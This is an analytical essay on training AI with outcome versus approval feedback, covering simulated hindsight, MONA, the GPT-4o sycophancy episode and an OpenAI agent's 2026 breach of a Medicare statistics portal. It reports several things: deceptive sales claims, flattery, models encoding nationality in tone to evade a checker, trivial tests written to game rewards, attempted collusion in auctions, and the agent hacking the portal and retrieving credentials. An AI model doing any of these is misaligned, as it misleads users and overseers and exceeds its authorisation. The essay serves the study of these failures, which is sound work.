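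The participants spent imaginary money to meet needs they had been assigned. They learned the true result from the product table rather than from a language model's guess. The study is therefore good evidence that the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes gave people better advice, but it didn't test how accurate a simulation has to be.

Liang and colleagues separately compared their simulated customer's preferences with those of real people. The model agreed with the majority in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but a model with a true agreement rate of 75% or 80% could also match the majority in all ten.

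### What the customer never finds out

Most of these results come from *partial hindsight*, in which customers learn only about the product they bought. With *oracle hindsight*, they learn everything relevant, including how the other products compare. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, because someone who buys a television rarely finds out about the ones they didn't buy.

A chatbot can exploit the gap between a customer's rating and the true utility of a purchase. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight falsely said that only A did, and the customer bought it. The customer would have been satisfied, having seen that A met the requirement but not that B did too for less. The true utility was 770/950, or 0.81. In the experiments with Llama-2-7B, training with oracle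 hindsight, which also reveals the alternatives, aligned ratings with utility.

### Why a wrong simulator might still be good enough

Language models make mistakes when they simulate outcomes, but Liang and colleagues argue that the method can tolerate them. Let *z* be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, *s* the facts about the products, and *U*(*s*, *z*) the utility the customer can expect by acting on *z* when the facts are *s*. The two kinds of feedback then estimate different averages:

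$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s, z)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

In the foresight average, the facts come from *b*, the customer's own beliefs, which depend on the conversation. The chatbot can raise this average by changing what the customer believes about the televisions, even if the customer then makes a terrible choice. In the hindsight average, the facts come from the simulator's beliefs *P*. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't change *P* and can affect this average only through what the customer decides to do.

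Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort anything, even if the simulator is inaccurate. The results with the chatbot's own model as the simulator give this some support. That model simulated outcomes less accurately, but utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

The argument holds for mistakes that are equally likely to favour any product, but not when the simulator repeatedly makes the same mistake. The chatbot can't cause such a mistake, but it can exploit one by persuading customers to make purchases that the simulator already misjudges. Suppose option B is a 4K television, but the simulator treats it as 8K. A simulated customer who buys B for $1,010 scores 1, while one who buys C scores only 1,010/1,438, or 0.70. The chatbot therefore earns more by steering customers to B, and the easiest way to do that is to tell them it has 8K resolution.

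### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs in simulators have long dealt with this problem. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes *simulator exploitation* as producing strategies that do very well in the simulator but fail badly in the real world.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem in terms of rankings. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the average reward that a strategy π earns in the real world *T*, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ what it earns in the simulator *T′*. The simulator is exploitable if there are two strategies for which

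$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

The paper proves that when an agent can vary its behaviour freely and in small steps, a simulator either ranks every pair of strategies exactly as the real world does or ranks at least one pair the wrong way round. A simulator that misses some differences between strategies will therefore also get at least one backwards. The proof leaves aside cases where all strategies earn the same. Even when the agent is limited to a short list of strategies, the simulator can still rank a pair the wrong way round.

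The proof doesn't show that training will find the reversed pair, or that the mistake will be costly. If we ignore small reversals, the same paper shows that a simulator can be safe for plans up to a certain length. This creates a tension with a result in *RLHS*. Liang and colleagues prove that simulating further ahead makes hindsight feedback more accurate, because the error from stopping after *N* steps is at most

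$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in a step. If γ is 0.9 and the gap is 1, the limit falls from 3.1 after ten steps to 0.05 after fifty. This formula covers only the error from stopping early. A flawed simulator can become less accurate with every step, so a longer simulation may be less reliable overall.

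Some evidence suggests that language models don't easily learn what a simulator rewards. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a simulator scored a model's plans for getting round systems of rules. The researchers collected 441 pairs of plans for the same situation, one that had scored and one that hadn't, and found that the model couldn't reliably tell which the simulator would reward. People also checked the actions the simulator had recorded and found them reasonable in 86% of their judgements.

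This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can learn a habit that exploits the simulator if the habit earns rewards, even if the model can't predict the simulator's output. The remaining 14% also matters more if the mistakes follow a pattern.

Developers can make simulators harder to exploit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* trains the simulator against an opponent that looks for the strategy whose simulated value differs most from its real value. This requires real outcomes for comparison. When the goal is a definite change in a computer system, developers can also check for that change directly instead of asking a language model to judge the result. *LOGIGEN* (2026) has agents serve simulated customers and rewards them based on whether the database ends up in the correct state, so a convincing conversation alone earns no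 reward.

### Solutions that nobody can simulate

In the television store, someone had already written down the facts that decided the outcome, so the simulator only had to compare a customer's requirement with a product's features. Nobody has those facts for a new bridge paint. Simulating ten winters would require a model of how the formula reacts with salt and steel, and the chemists don't understand that reaction.

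A simulated outcome is a forecast, and showing it to the evaluator as if it had happened doesn't add evidence. Hindsight simulation replaces the customer's forecast with the simulator's, which helps when the simulator has better information than the customer and no incentive to mislead. For a solution that goes beyond existing knowledge, the simulator may have no better information than anyone else. In the 1980s, a simulation of heart patients based on what cardiologists believed would probably have predicted that encainide and flecainide saved lives.

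Using the same AI system to propose and simulate a solution makes this worse. If the system recommends a paint based on the false assumption that a pigment stops rust, its simulation will probably contain the same mistake. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as AI models get better at predicting the world. That is plausible for shopping advice, but more capable systems may also propose solutions that are harder to simulate.

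### Playing the same game again

A simulator doesn't have to approximate a world that is already a computer program. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) studies Freeciv, a free game in which players build rival empires over many turns. The game shows a running score for each player, but a player can raise their score now in ways that weaken their empire later. Liu and colleagues call a pair of positions a *scoreboard trap* when the one with the higher current score leads to the worse final result.

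To find the traps, the researchers saved games partway through and had the game's built-in computer players finish each one eight times. They averaged the final scores and compared only positions whose averages clearly differed. In Freeciv, 26% of the pairs were traps, and the rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last. Across eight strategy games, the rate ranged from 8% in backgammon to 68% in Othello, where a player with more discs in the middle of the game is often losing. The current score is a surrogate endpoint, and in Othello a lower current score is a better sign than a higher one.

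Most of these pairs came from different games, so an empire might have fallen behind later because of a poor map. Liu and colleagues also compared games that an AI agent had played from the same start, with the same map and opponents, so that the differences came from the agent's own play. Traps still made up 18% to 23% of the pairs up to turn 69 of 120, and 7% to 10% after that.

Language models were bad at spotting traps. The researchers showed six of them two positions and asked which would end better. On trap pairs, the models were right 26% to 34% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best. Warning the models that the score could mislead hardly helped.

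Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,800 pairs labelled with how the games had ended. It was right on 77.5% of new trap pairs, and it also beat the larger models on ordinary pairs. In a smaller experiment, they trained one version on replayed results and another on GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions of the same pairs. The first was right on 61% of trap pairs and the second on 39%. Only the labels differed, which makes this the cleanest comparison here of outcomes with opinions.

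The trained judge was less useful as a reward. Liu and colleagues used it to train an agent to play Freeciv. In the stage of training that started with 80 turns left, the judge improved the agent's final score by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 for rewarding only the final score and 0.8 for rewarding the current score. But over the full 120-turn game, the agent trained on the judge alone ended at 21.3 points, below the agents trained on the final score (23.2) and the current score (23.3). The best combination of rewards reached 23.4, practically the same as those two agents.

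One reason is that the judge could hardly rank positions from the opening turns. At every stage of the agent's own games, the current score tracked the final result better than the judge did, even though the score failed on the traps. Waiting for a computer game to end also takes little time, so there was little to gain by avoiding it.

Replay can show what would have happened under a different choice, which real-world outcomes can't. The same empire can go to war in one copy of the game and build libraries in another. But the result still depends on who plays the rest of the game. Liu and colleagues' replays mostly measured how well the built-in players would do from a position. A position that is excellent for a new strategy might look poor if those players never find the strategy. Similarly, if weaker players had taken over from AlphaGo after Move 37, they might never have made use of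 the stone it placed.

### Two days of flattery

Real users gave misleading foresight feedback on a much larger scale in April 2025. On the 24th and 25th, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By the 27th the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

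The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company doesn't report testing how much each change contributed.

The warning signs before the release were weak. OpenAI tested the new version with a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

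The trial with users had a proper comparison group, so it dealt with the counterfactual, but its measure was weak. People often like being agreed with, so more weeks of thumbs-up ratings might only have made OpenAI more confident.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is a step towards hindsight feedback, but it may not go far enough. Liang and colleagues' shoppers became dissatisfied because someone told them that their product didn't meet the requirement. A person who quits a job after flattering advice may never learn how franker advice would have turned out, and could remain satisfied with the assistant for years. Simulating that person's alternative career would be far harder than looking up a television's resolution.

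The two or three days of real use exposed the problem, but only after OpenAI had released the update to a service with 500 million weekly users. The expert testers had noticed it earlier by judging the model's behaviour directly, without seeing any outcomes.

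## Rewarding consequences or rewarding approval in training

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o rewarded answers that users immediately liked, which probably helped make the model sycophantic. To avoid this, a developer can reward later consequences instead, or keep rewarding approval but get it from more careful people. *Outcome-based supervision* means training or judging a system by the results of its actions, and *process-based supervision* means doing so by whether each step makes sense to an overseer beforehand.

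The choice between consequences and approval has larger effects in training than in a single test. A drug trial doesn't change the molecule it tests, but training changes the model after every reward, so the model can learn to exploit a flaw in the outcome measure.

### The case for rewarding consequences

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They write that experts currently tend to judge an action without seeing what it leads to. This usually sets an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover strategies that the expert underrates.

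Silver and Sutton argue partly from history. An AI system that learned to reason from experts 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one that learned from experts 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect AI systems will have to do the same.

They call signals from the environment *grounded rewards*. The table lists four of their examples and, for each, one way the reward could rise without progress towards the goal.

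| Goal | Suggested reward | How the reward could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Better health | Resting heart rate, sleep and activity | A beta blocker slows the heart of someone who is no fitter |
| Learning a language | Exam results | The student memorises past papers |
| Less global warming | Measured carbon dioxide | A recession cuts emissions, and the agent gets the credit |
| A stronger material | Strength in a materials simulator | The simulator leaves out a weakness, such as corrosion |

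People can also provide grounded rewards if they have experienced the result. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, and Silver and Sutton expect that feedback to produce better recipes than the opinion of an expert who has only read them.

They are right that judgement in advance can be poor. The experts in Si and colleagues' study could hardly predict which research ideas would work, and cardiologists had a sensible argument for the heart drugs that killed patients in CAST. But their evidence that learning from experience works comes from easier cases. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with proof-checking software. A proof checker, like the rules of Go, gives an exact answer almost immediately. By contrast, resting heart rate is a surrogate endpoint,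 and carbon dioxide levels are affected by far too many things to show what one agent achieved.

### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton accept that a general-purpose assistant can't pursue one fixed signal. They suggest a reward that adapts to the user. In a simple version, the agent maximises

$$R_w = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where each *x* is a measurement, such as steps walked or hours slept, and each *w* is a weight. If the user asks to get fitter, the system gives weight to heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the weights to raise that satisfaction. Silver and Sutton would use a neural network instead of a weighted sum, but it would have the same two levels. The agent optimises the measurements, while a slower process optimises the user's feedback by changing which measurements count.

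Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting autonomously for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that such agents may be harder to interpret. But they expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice when it is causing distress and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad reward by trial and error, for example by changing the goal of an agent that makes paperclips before it uses up the Earth's resources. Real-world experiments also take time, which may put a "natural brake" on how fast AI systems improve themselves. They add that none of this guarantees that an agent will have the right goals.

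Critics object that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every setting rewards something harmful. For any mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps, the best-scoring plan might be one the user would hate, such as relentless nagging or secret medication. The agent can also raise the user's measured satisfaction, for example through flattery.

The critics' deeper objection is that trial and error could fail with an agent that plans well enough. Developers now fix bad behaviour by noticing it, changing the reward or the training tasks, and training again. Such an agent could foresee this and hide whatever would prompt a correction. Developers would then see the bad behaviour stop, just as if the correction had worked. Critics add that today's language models picked up many ordinary human habits by imitating human text, so their fairly decent behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent that learned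 almost everything from rewards would behave.

Others reply that the usual corrections should keep working. They argue that if a model can learn that correct answers earn a reward, it can also learn that lying and cheating lose the reward, since developers can detect both. Some also suspect that developers will have to solve most reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, because an agent that constantly cheats is not very useful.

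These replies are convincing for exploits that people can see, but much weaker for an exploit that looks like success, because nobody would know to penalise it and the developer could sell the result. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether exploits will stay visible as systems improve, which experience with weaker systems can't settle. The natural brake is also limited, because it would slow an agent that needs drug trials but not one whose experiments run on a computer in an hour.

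### The case for judging each step

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the opposite case in 2022 for Ought, a research organisation working on AI tools for reviewing scientific literature. They pointed out that people often trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, without having watched a series of similar telescopes succeed or fail.

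They argue on practical grounds that outcomes are scarce for many of the most important decisions. Someone who wants to predict a vaccine's effects over several decades, or choose a policy on AI, can't collect thousands of results to train on. A developer who relies on outcomes will therefore make faster progress on tasks with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos, than on the tasks society most needs help with.

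They also expect systems to game outcome measures. A measure that can't fully distinguish what seems good from what is good will eventually reward a capable system for corrupting sensors or institutions, if that is easier than doing the work.

Stuhlmüller and Byun propose breaking a long task into short ones that people can judge separately. They compare three ways to build an AI adviser for a business:

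- With outcome-based supervision, the developer trains it on returns from past hiring and product decisions.
- With process-based supervision, it learns to recommend what a well-informed manager would approve of beforehand.
- With a mixture of the two, it uses a forecast of long-term results only to choose among options that the manager already considers about equally good.

They admit that the history of machine learning supports their opponents. Researchers once built vision and language systems from separate parts that each had an understandable function, but systems trained as a whole on the final result later outperformed them. A developer can almost always improve a single measure by training the whole system on it, so companies will feel pressure to do so.

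Process-based supervision also depends on people knowing what a good process looks like. The telescope's engineers could trust their plan partly because they had learned from earlier spacecraft which materials and motors survive in space. The chemists who can't explain the new bridge paint have no such knowledge. An overseer who approved only of steps that made sense would reject the formula, whether it was a genuine solution or an exploit.

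### More time to interfere

Waiting longer often brings the measurement closer to what people want. Ten winters outdoors are a better test of a paint than a week of salt spray. But an AI system that stays active during the wait also has more time to affect the result.

Suppose an AI system that proposed the paint also manages the bridges for the next ten years. It could schedule inspections just after each repainting, persuade inspectors that a rusty patch is harmless, or leave bad readings out of the database. If it only supplied the formula, it would have none of these opportunities. The danger comes from the number of actions the system can take before the outcome is judged. That number may be large even when the delay is short, because a software agent can take thousands of actions in an afternoon.

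Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2019 warning by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, when discussing agents that learn to seem good without being good. They focus on *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires several steps together. In their grid world, moving a block in front of the camera brings no reward by itself. It helps only because the agent can later push in two blocks without the camera ending the episode.

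An overseer who looks at one step at a time may see nothing wrong with such a plan, and can't check every plan in advance. An agent with four moves has four options for its next step, but about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 steps, the most the grid world allows.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It builds on Christiano's 2014 description of agents that do what their overseer would approve of. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, but that reward includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later.

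Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in situation $s_i$ to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for a step and *T* is the last step. The sum adds up all future rewards, averaged over what might happen, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA replaces this with

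$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

The experiment where a model writes tests and then code shows the difference. The reward for correct tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for passing them. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn full marks for correctness, but the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring some small penalties, ordinary reinforcement learning gives a total of 0.7 for writing thorough tests and 1.1 for writing trivial ones. MONA gives 0.1 for either, because the reward for the code doesn't count towards the choice of tests. The model therefore has no reason to switch to trivial tests, though it might have a slight one if they were easier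 to get right.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a *causal influence diagram*, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if some path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward it is trying to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a path leads to every later reward:

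$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

The agent therefore has a control incentive over every state and reward from the current step to the end. With MONA, the only paths to a reward that counts are

$$a_i \to s_i \to r_i^I \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_i \to s_i \to r_i^A$$

The agent has an incentive to control the current state, its immediate reward and the approval, but nothing that happens later. The prospect of scoring twice therefore gives it no reason to block the camera.

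The theorem describes what training rewards, and a model may behave differently. The model could have picked up bad habits in earlier training, or it could take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good. Farquhar and colleagues mention Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a model trained this way might still learn to plan ahead internally. The agent also still has an incentive to control the approval, so it may learn to mislead the overseer about its current step.

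### What happened in the three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on three tasks with both methods. The first two tasks had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model. The percentages for the camera task come from *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which reports data that Farquhar's team released.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
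|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | High measured reward, poor code on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better code on hidden tests |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide | Beat the best possible score without using nationality | Roughly matched that score |
| Push one block into a hole | Blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases, behaved as intended in 7.7% | Blocked the camera in 0.0%, behaved as intended in 99.9% |

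Both methods used the same supervision, with a reward at every step, and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. Rewarding each step is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of hacking if the system also learns from the final result. Developers who add step-by-step ratings to ordinary training would be wrong to assume that the ratings solve the problem.

The loan task shows how well a hack can be hidden. The researchers made up applications from English and Welsh people and arranged the correct answers so that nationality predicted all of them, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted only 70%. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, then decide from its own summary. Another model checked the summaries for any reference to nationality.

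The model trained the ordinary way encoded applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary described her finances favourably when the application called her Welsh, but warned that she had very little money left over when the researchers changed only her nationality to English. The checker gave almost no penalties, so its reports would have reassured an overseer.

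In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the checker's score and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. They suspect the model tended to avoid the subject before this training. If so, a model can hide its reasoning even when nobody has penalised it for being open.

All three tasks were built to bring out hacking, so they don't show how common it would be elsewhere. In the coding task, the team told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways. Incentives also don't always produce the behaviour they reward. In a fourth task, two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave them a reason to collude. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other, including coded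 opening bids, but went back to competing. The researchers think the complicated training set-up was probably responsible.

### When approval depends on the outcome

An overseer's forecast may be wrong, so the overseer could instead wait and base approval on what really happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan task. For each summary, they had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used that decision's score as the approval. They still trained the agent one step at a time.

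The hacking came back because the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy responded to that tone. The decisions again depended on the applicant's nationality. With the fixed copy deciding, the agent had no future self to cooperate with, but it could still earn approval by influencing the copy's decisions.

In the diagram, if approval depends on later events, an arrow runs from those events to approval. This creates a path from the action through the events to a reward the agent is trained to maximize, so the agent again has an incentive to control what happens before the judgement. Training on one step at a time doesn't remove this incentive if the reward for that step depends on what happens afterward.

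This is the most important result here for training AI systems on delayed outcomes, but it comes from one artificial task. The outcome was a model's decision, scored within the same training run without waiting to see whether a real loan was repaid. The scoring was also deliberately flawed, because it rewarded using nationality. Learning from outcomes would have been harmless if the outcome measure had matched what people wanted. The experiment shows that short-sighted training can't protect against a flawed outcome measure once approval is calculated from that measure.

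Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts whether the step will be useful to the agent, without seeing what it does next.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task from that point, perhaps in a simulator, and sees how well it goes.
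5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which makes the method the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

A prediction market that accurately forecasts a flawed measure has the same flaw as the measure, even without access to the outcome. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why.

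This also complicates the case for simulated hindsight. Liang and colleagues used it to stop a chatbot from misleading customers within a single conversation, a problem that MONA doesn't address. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep approval independent of outcomes and find other ways to stop an agent from misleading its overseer in a single step. Each approach allows a kind of gaming that the other tries to prevent, and neither team tested both kinds together.

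In the original camera task, the approval came from a calculation that had the intended behaviour built in. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with two small models that estimated, from examples, how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to hacking. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best version never hacked but did what was intended only 11.9% of the time.

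The zero hacking rate is not very reassuring, because the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that has learned very little won't have learned to hack. The models that gave the approval had also seen labelled examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody knows what the hack looks like. Heath describes the runs as pilots and attributes the failures to insufficient training. The runs leave open whether an imperfect overseer can teach an agent to do the task well without bringing the hacking back.

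### The good strategies such an agent misses

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA learns only what its overseer finds promising, so it won't learn strategies that nobody understands, whether harmful or excellent. They say it would be difficult, if not impossible, to get Move 37 this way. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they considered the risks limited. They proposed it for much more capable systems, and for special cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

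But the ceiling isn't as hard as Silver and Sutton's phrase suggests. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent can do better than the expert who guides it. Suppose the approval for each action equals the average result if an expert, whose strategy is π, took over afterwards. Then for every situation *s*,

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_{\pi}(s)$$

where *V* is the average total reward from that situation onwards. In chess, for example, the agent would choose the move that gives the expert the best prospects, every time. The expert may often miss that move during a real game, so a long series of such choices can add up to much stronger play.

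The proof assumes that the approval is accurate. It also measures success by the environment's reward, which may be flawed in practice. The approval will undervalue a move that helps only if a better player follows it up. If the approval instead reflected the prospects of a perfect player, the method would produce perfect play, but an overseer who could judge those prospects would have little need for the agent's help.

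How much people lose by giving up strategies they don't understand depends on the field. In Go, a bad strategy can do no worse than lose a game, so DeepMind had good reason to reward winning. In a system that manages a power grid, an exploit could cause a blackout, while an improvement that people don't understand might save a few per cent of the fuel, so the operator could reasonably decide to do without such improvements.

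Farquhar and colleagues also tested an intermediate method, in which an agent learns from rewards over a horizon of a few steps, rather than just one, and relies on approval for the rest. In the camera task, agents with a very short horizon sometimes failed to finish, especially when the researchers added random errors to the approval. Agents with a medium horizon did what was intended, and agents with a long one learned to block the camera. Even with large errors in the approval, some horizon produced good performance without hacking. But the researchers could identify that horizon because they already knew what the hack was. A developer who didn't know would see the measured reward keep rising as the horizon grew, and couldn't tell from the reward where the hacking began.

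The method also depends on the size of each step. In the coding task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA doesn't prevent this because it takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately, which may severely limit a system that can do great damage in one action.

### Training on an outcome and auditing with it

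People can use outcomes without training on them. Farquhar and colleagues discovered the poor code by running tests that had never affected the model's reward, and they discovered the hidden use of nationality by changing the nationality on applications after training. Both audits worked because the models had received no reward for passing them.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 solutions, of which 800 are genuine and 200 are exploits. A later audit approves all the genuine ones and catches 90% of the exploits, so 20 exploits get through and about 2% of the approved solutions are bad. Now suppose the developer trains the system to pass the audit. The system still proposes 800 genuine solutions and 200 exploits, but it has learned to produce exploits that the audit catches only 10% of the time. Now 180 exploits get through, and about 18% of the approved solutions are bad. Because the approval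 rate has risen from 82% to 98%, the developer could easily mistake this for progress.

Farquhar and colleagues compare the effect of training against a weak monitor to antibiotic resistance. The training removes the bad behaviour the monitor detects and leaves the behaviour it misses. They suggest that an agent whose ransomware keeps setting off a scanner might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner no longer recognises it.

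A developer can cause the same problem without feeding the audit into the reward. If the developer retrains a model each time it fails the audit and keeps the first version that passes, the audit's results have shaped that version. Researchers face this problem when they repeatedly adjust a trading strategy and test it on the same past prices. An audit is most informative the first time, so developers who expect to need several audits should set aside separate tests for them.

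Even a fresh audit can mislead if genuine solutions are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were genuine, an audit that caught 90% of the 990 exploits would still approve 99 of them, about ten for every genuine solution. An audit may also fail if a capable system can work out that it is coming, even if no one trained the system to pass it.

Auditing is also slow, and gives far fewer results than training needs. But a few results can be enough to correct the overseers who give approval. CAST changed what doctors believed about suppressing irregular heartbeats, and a doctor who had read the results would no longer approve of the treatment. If overseers learn from audits like this, outcomes influence later training, but only by changing what the overseers believe. An agent then has much less precise control over its reward than it would if outcomes determined the reward directly, though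 a misleading audit could still give the overseers false beliefs.

Audits could also let people benefit from some solutions they don't understand. Engineers could test the bridge paint on a few bridges and, if it lasted, approve it for wider use before anyone had explained the chemistry. But an agent trained only on the chemists' approval would have little reason to propose the formula in the first place.

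## Harm that cannot be undone: the Medicare portal breach

Engineers can try a new paint on a few bridges because the worst outcome is that those bridges rust. A test of an AI agent with internet access has no such built-in limit on the harm it can do. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while the company was still training and testing the agent's underlying model, and nobody noticed for nearly eight weeks.

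### A question about skin medicines

The model was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which summarises the company's statement, says the model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. One of its tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them. On 18 June, it gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It opened non-public files there and wrote files of its own.

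The portal held only aggregated figures. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it contained no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him as calling the impact "relatively minor".

The table shows how slowly news of the breach travelled. The dates come mainly from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

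| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach in its records | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
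| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |

The 84 days mix two time zones. In Australia, the breach happened early on 19 June, so the wait was strictly 83 days.

### Why nobody knew

People have to wait to judge the bridge paint because rust takes years to form. The Medicare breach happened within hours and left traces in OpenAI's records, so the company could presumably have found it the same day. It went unnoticed for the first 54 days because nobody was looking. OpenAI attributed the next 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day.

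In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI then searched the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour and found the Medicare breach. The Australian government's systems had also missed the breach, so without the July incident it might still be unknown.

On 1 August, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it knew of no harm its training had done in Australia, but this would have been very weak evidence of safety because it hadn't checked. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face incident and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This was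 stronger evidence, although it was still a company's account of its own search.

The agent's answer might not have revealed the breach either. A grader who checked only whether the spending figure was correct would have had no reason to ask how the agent got it.

Even after people started looking, the first accounts were incomplete, and anyone who judged the harm from them would have underestimated it. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords, but said on 28 September that the model had retrieved some. Marles first described the agents' use of three other government websites as entirely normal. According to OpenAI's later statement, the agents had also obtained internal system records from a state crime-statistics office and had tried unsuccessfully to get round access controls at a national health institute.

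Some of the damage could be repaired. An agency can change passwords, and the government decided to move the portal's data to a newer platform. But the harm was small mainly because of what the portal happened to contain. In 2022, a breach at the insurer Medibank exposed personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers, and nobody could make those records private again. If the OpenAI agent had reached records like these, discovering the breach in August would have been too late to protect the patients' privacy.

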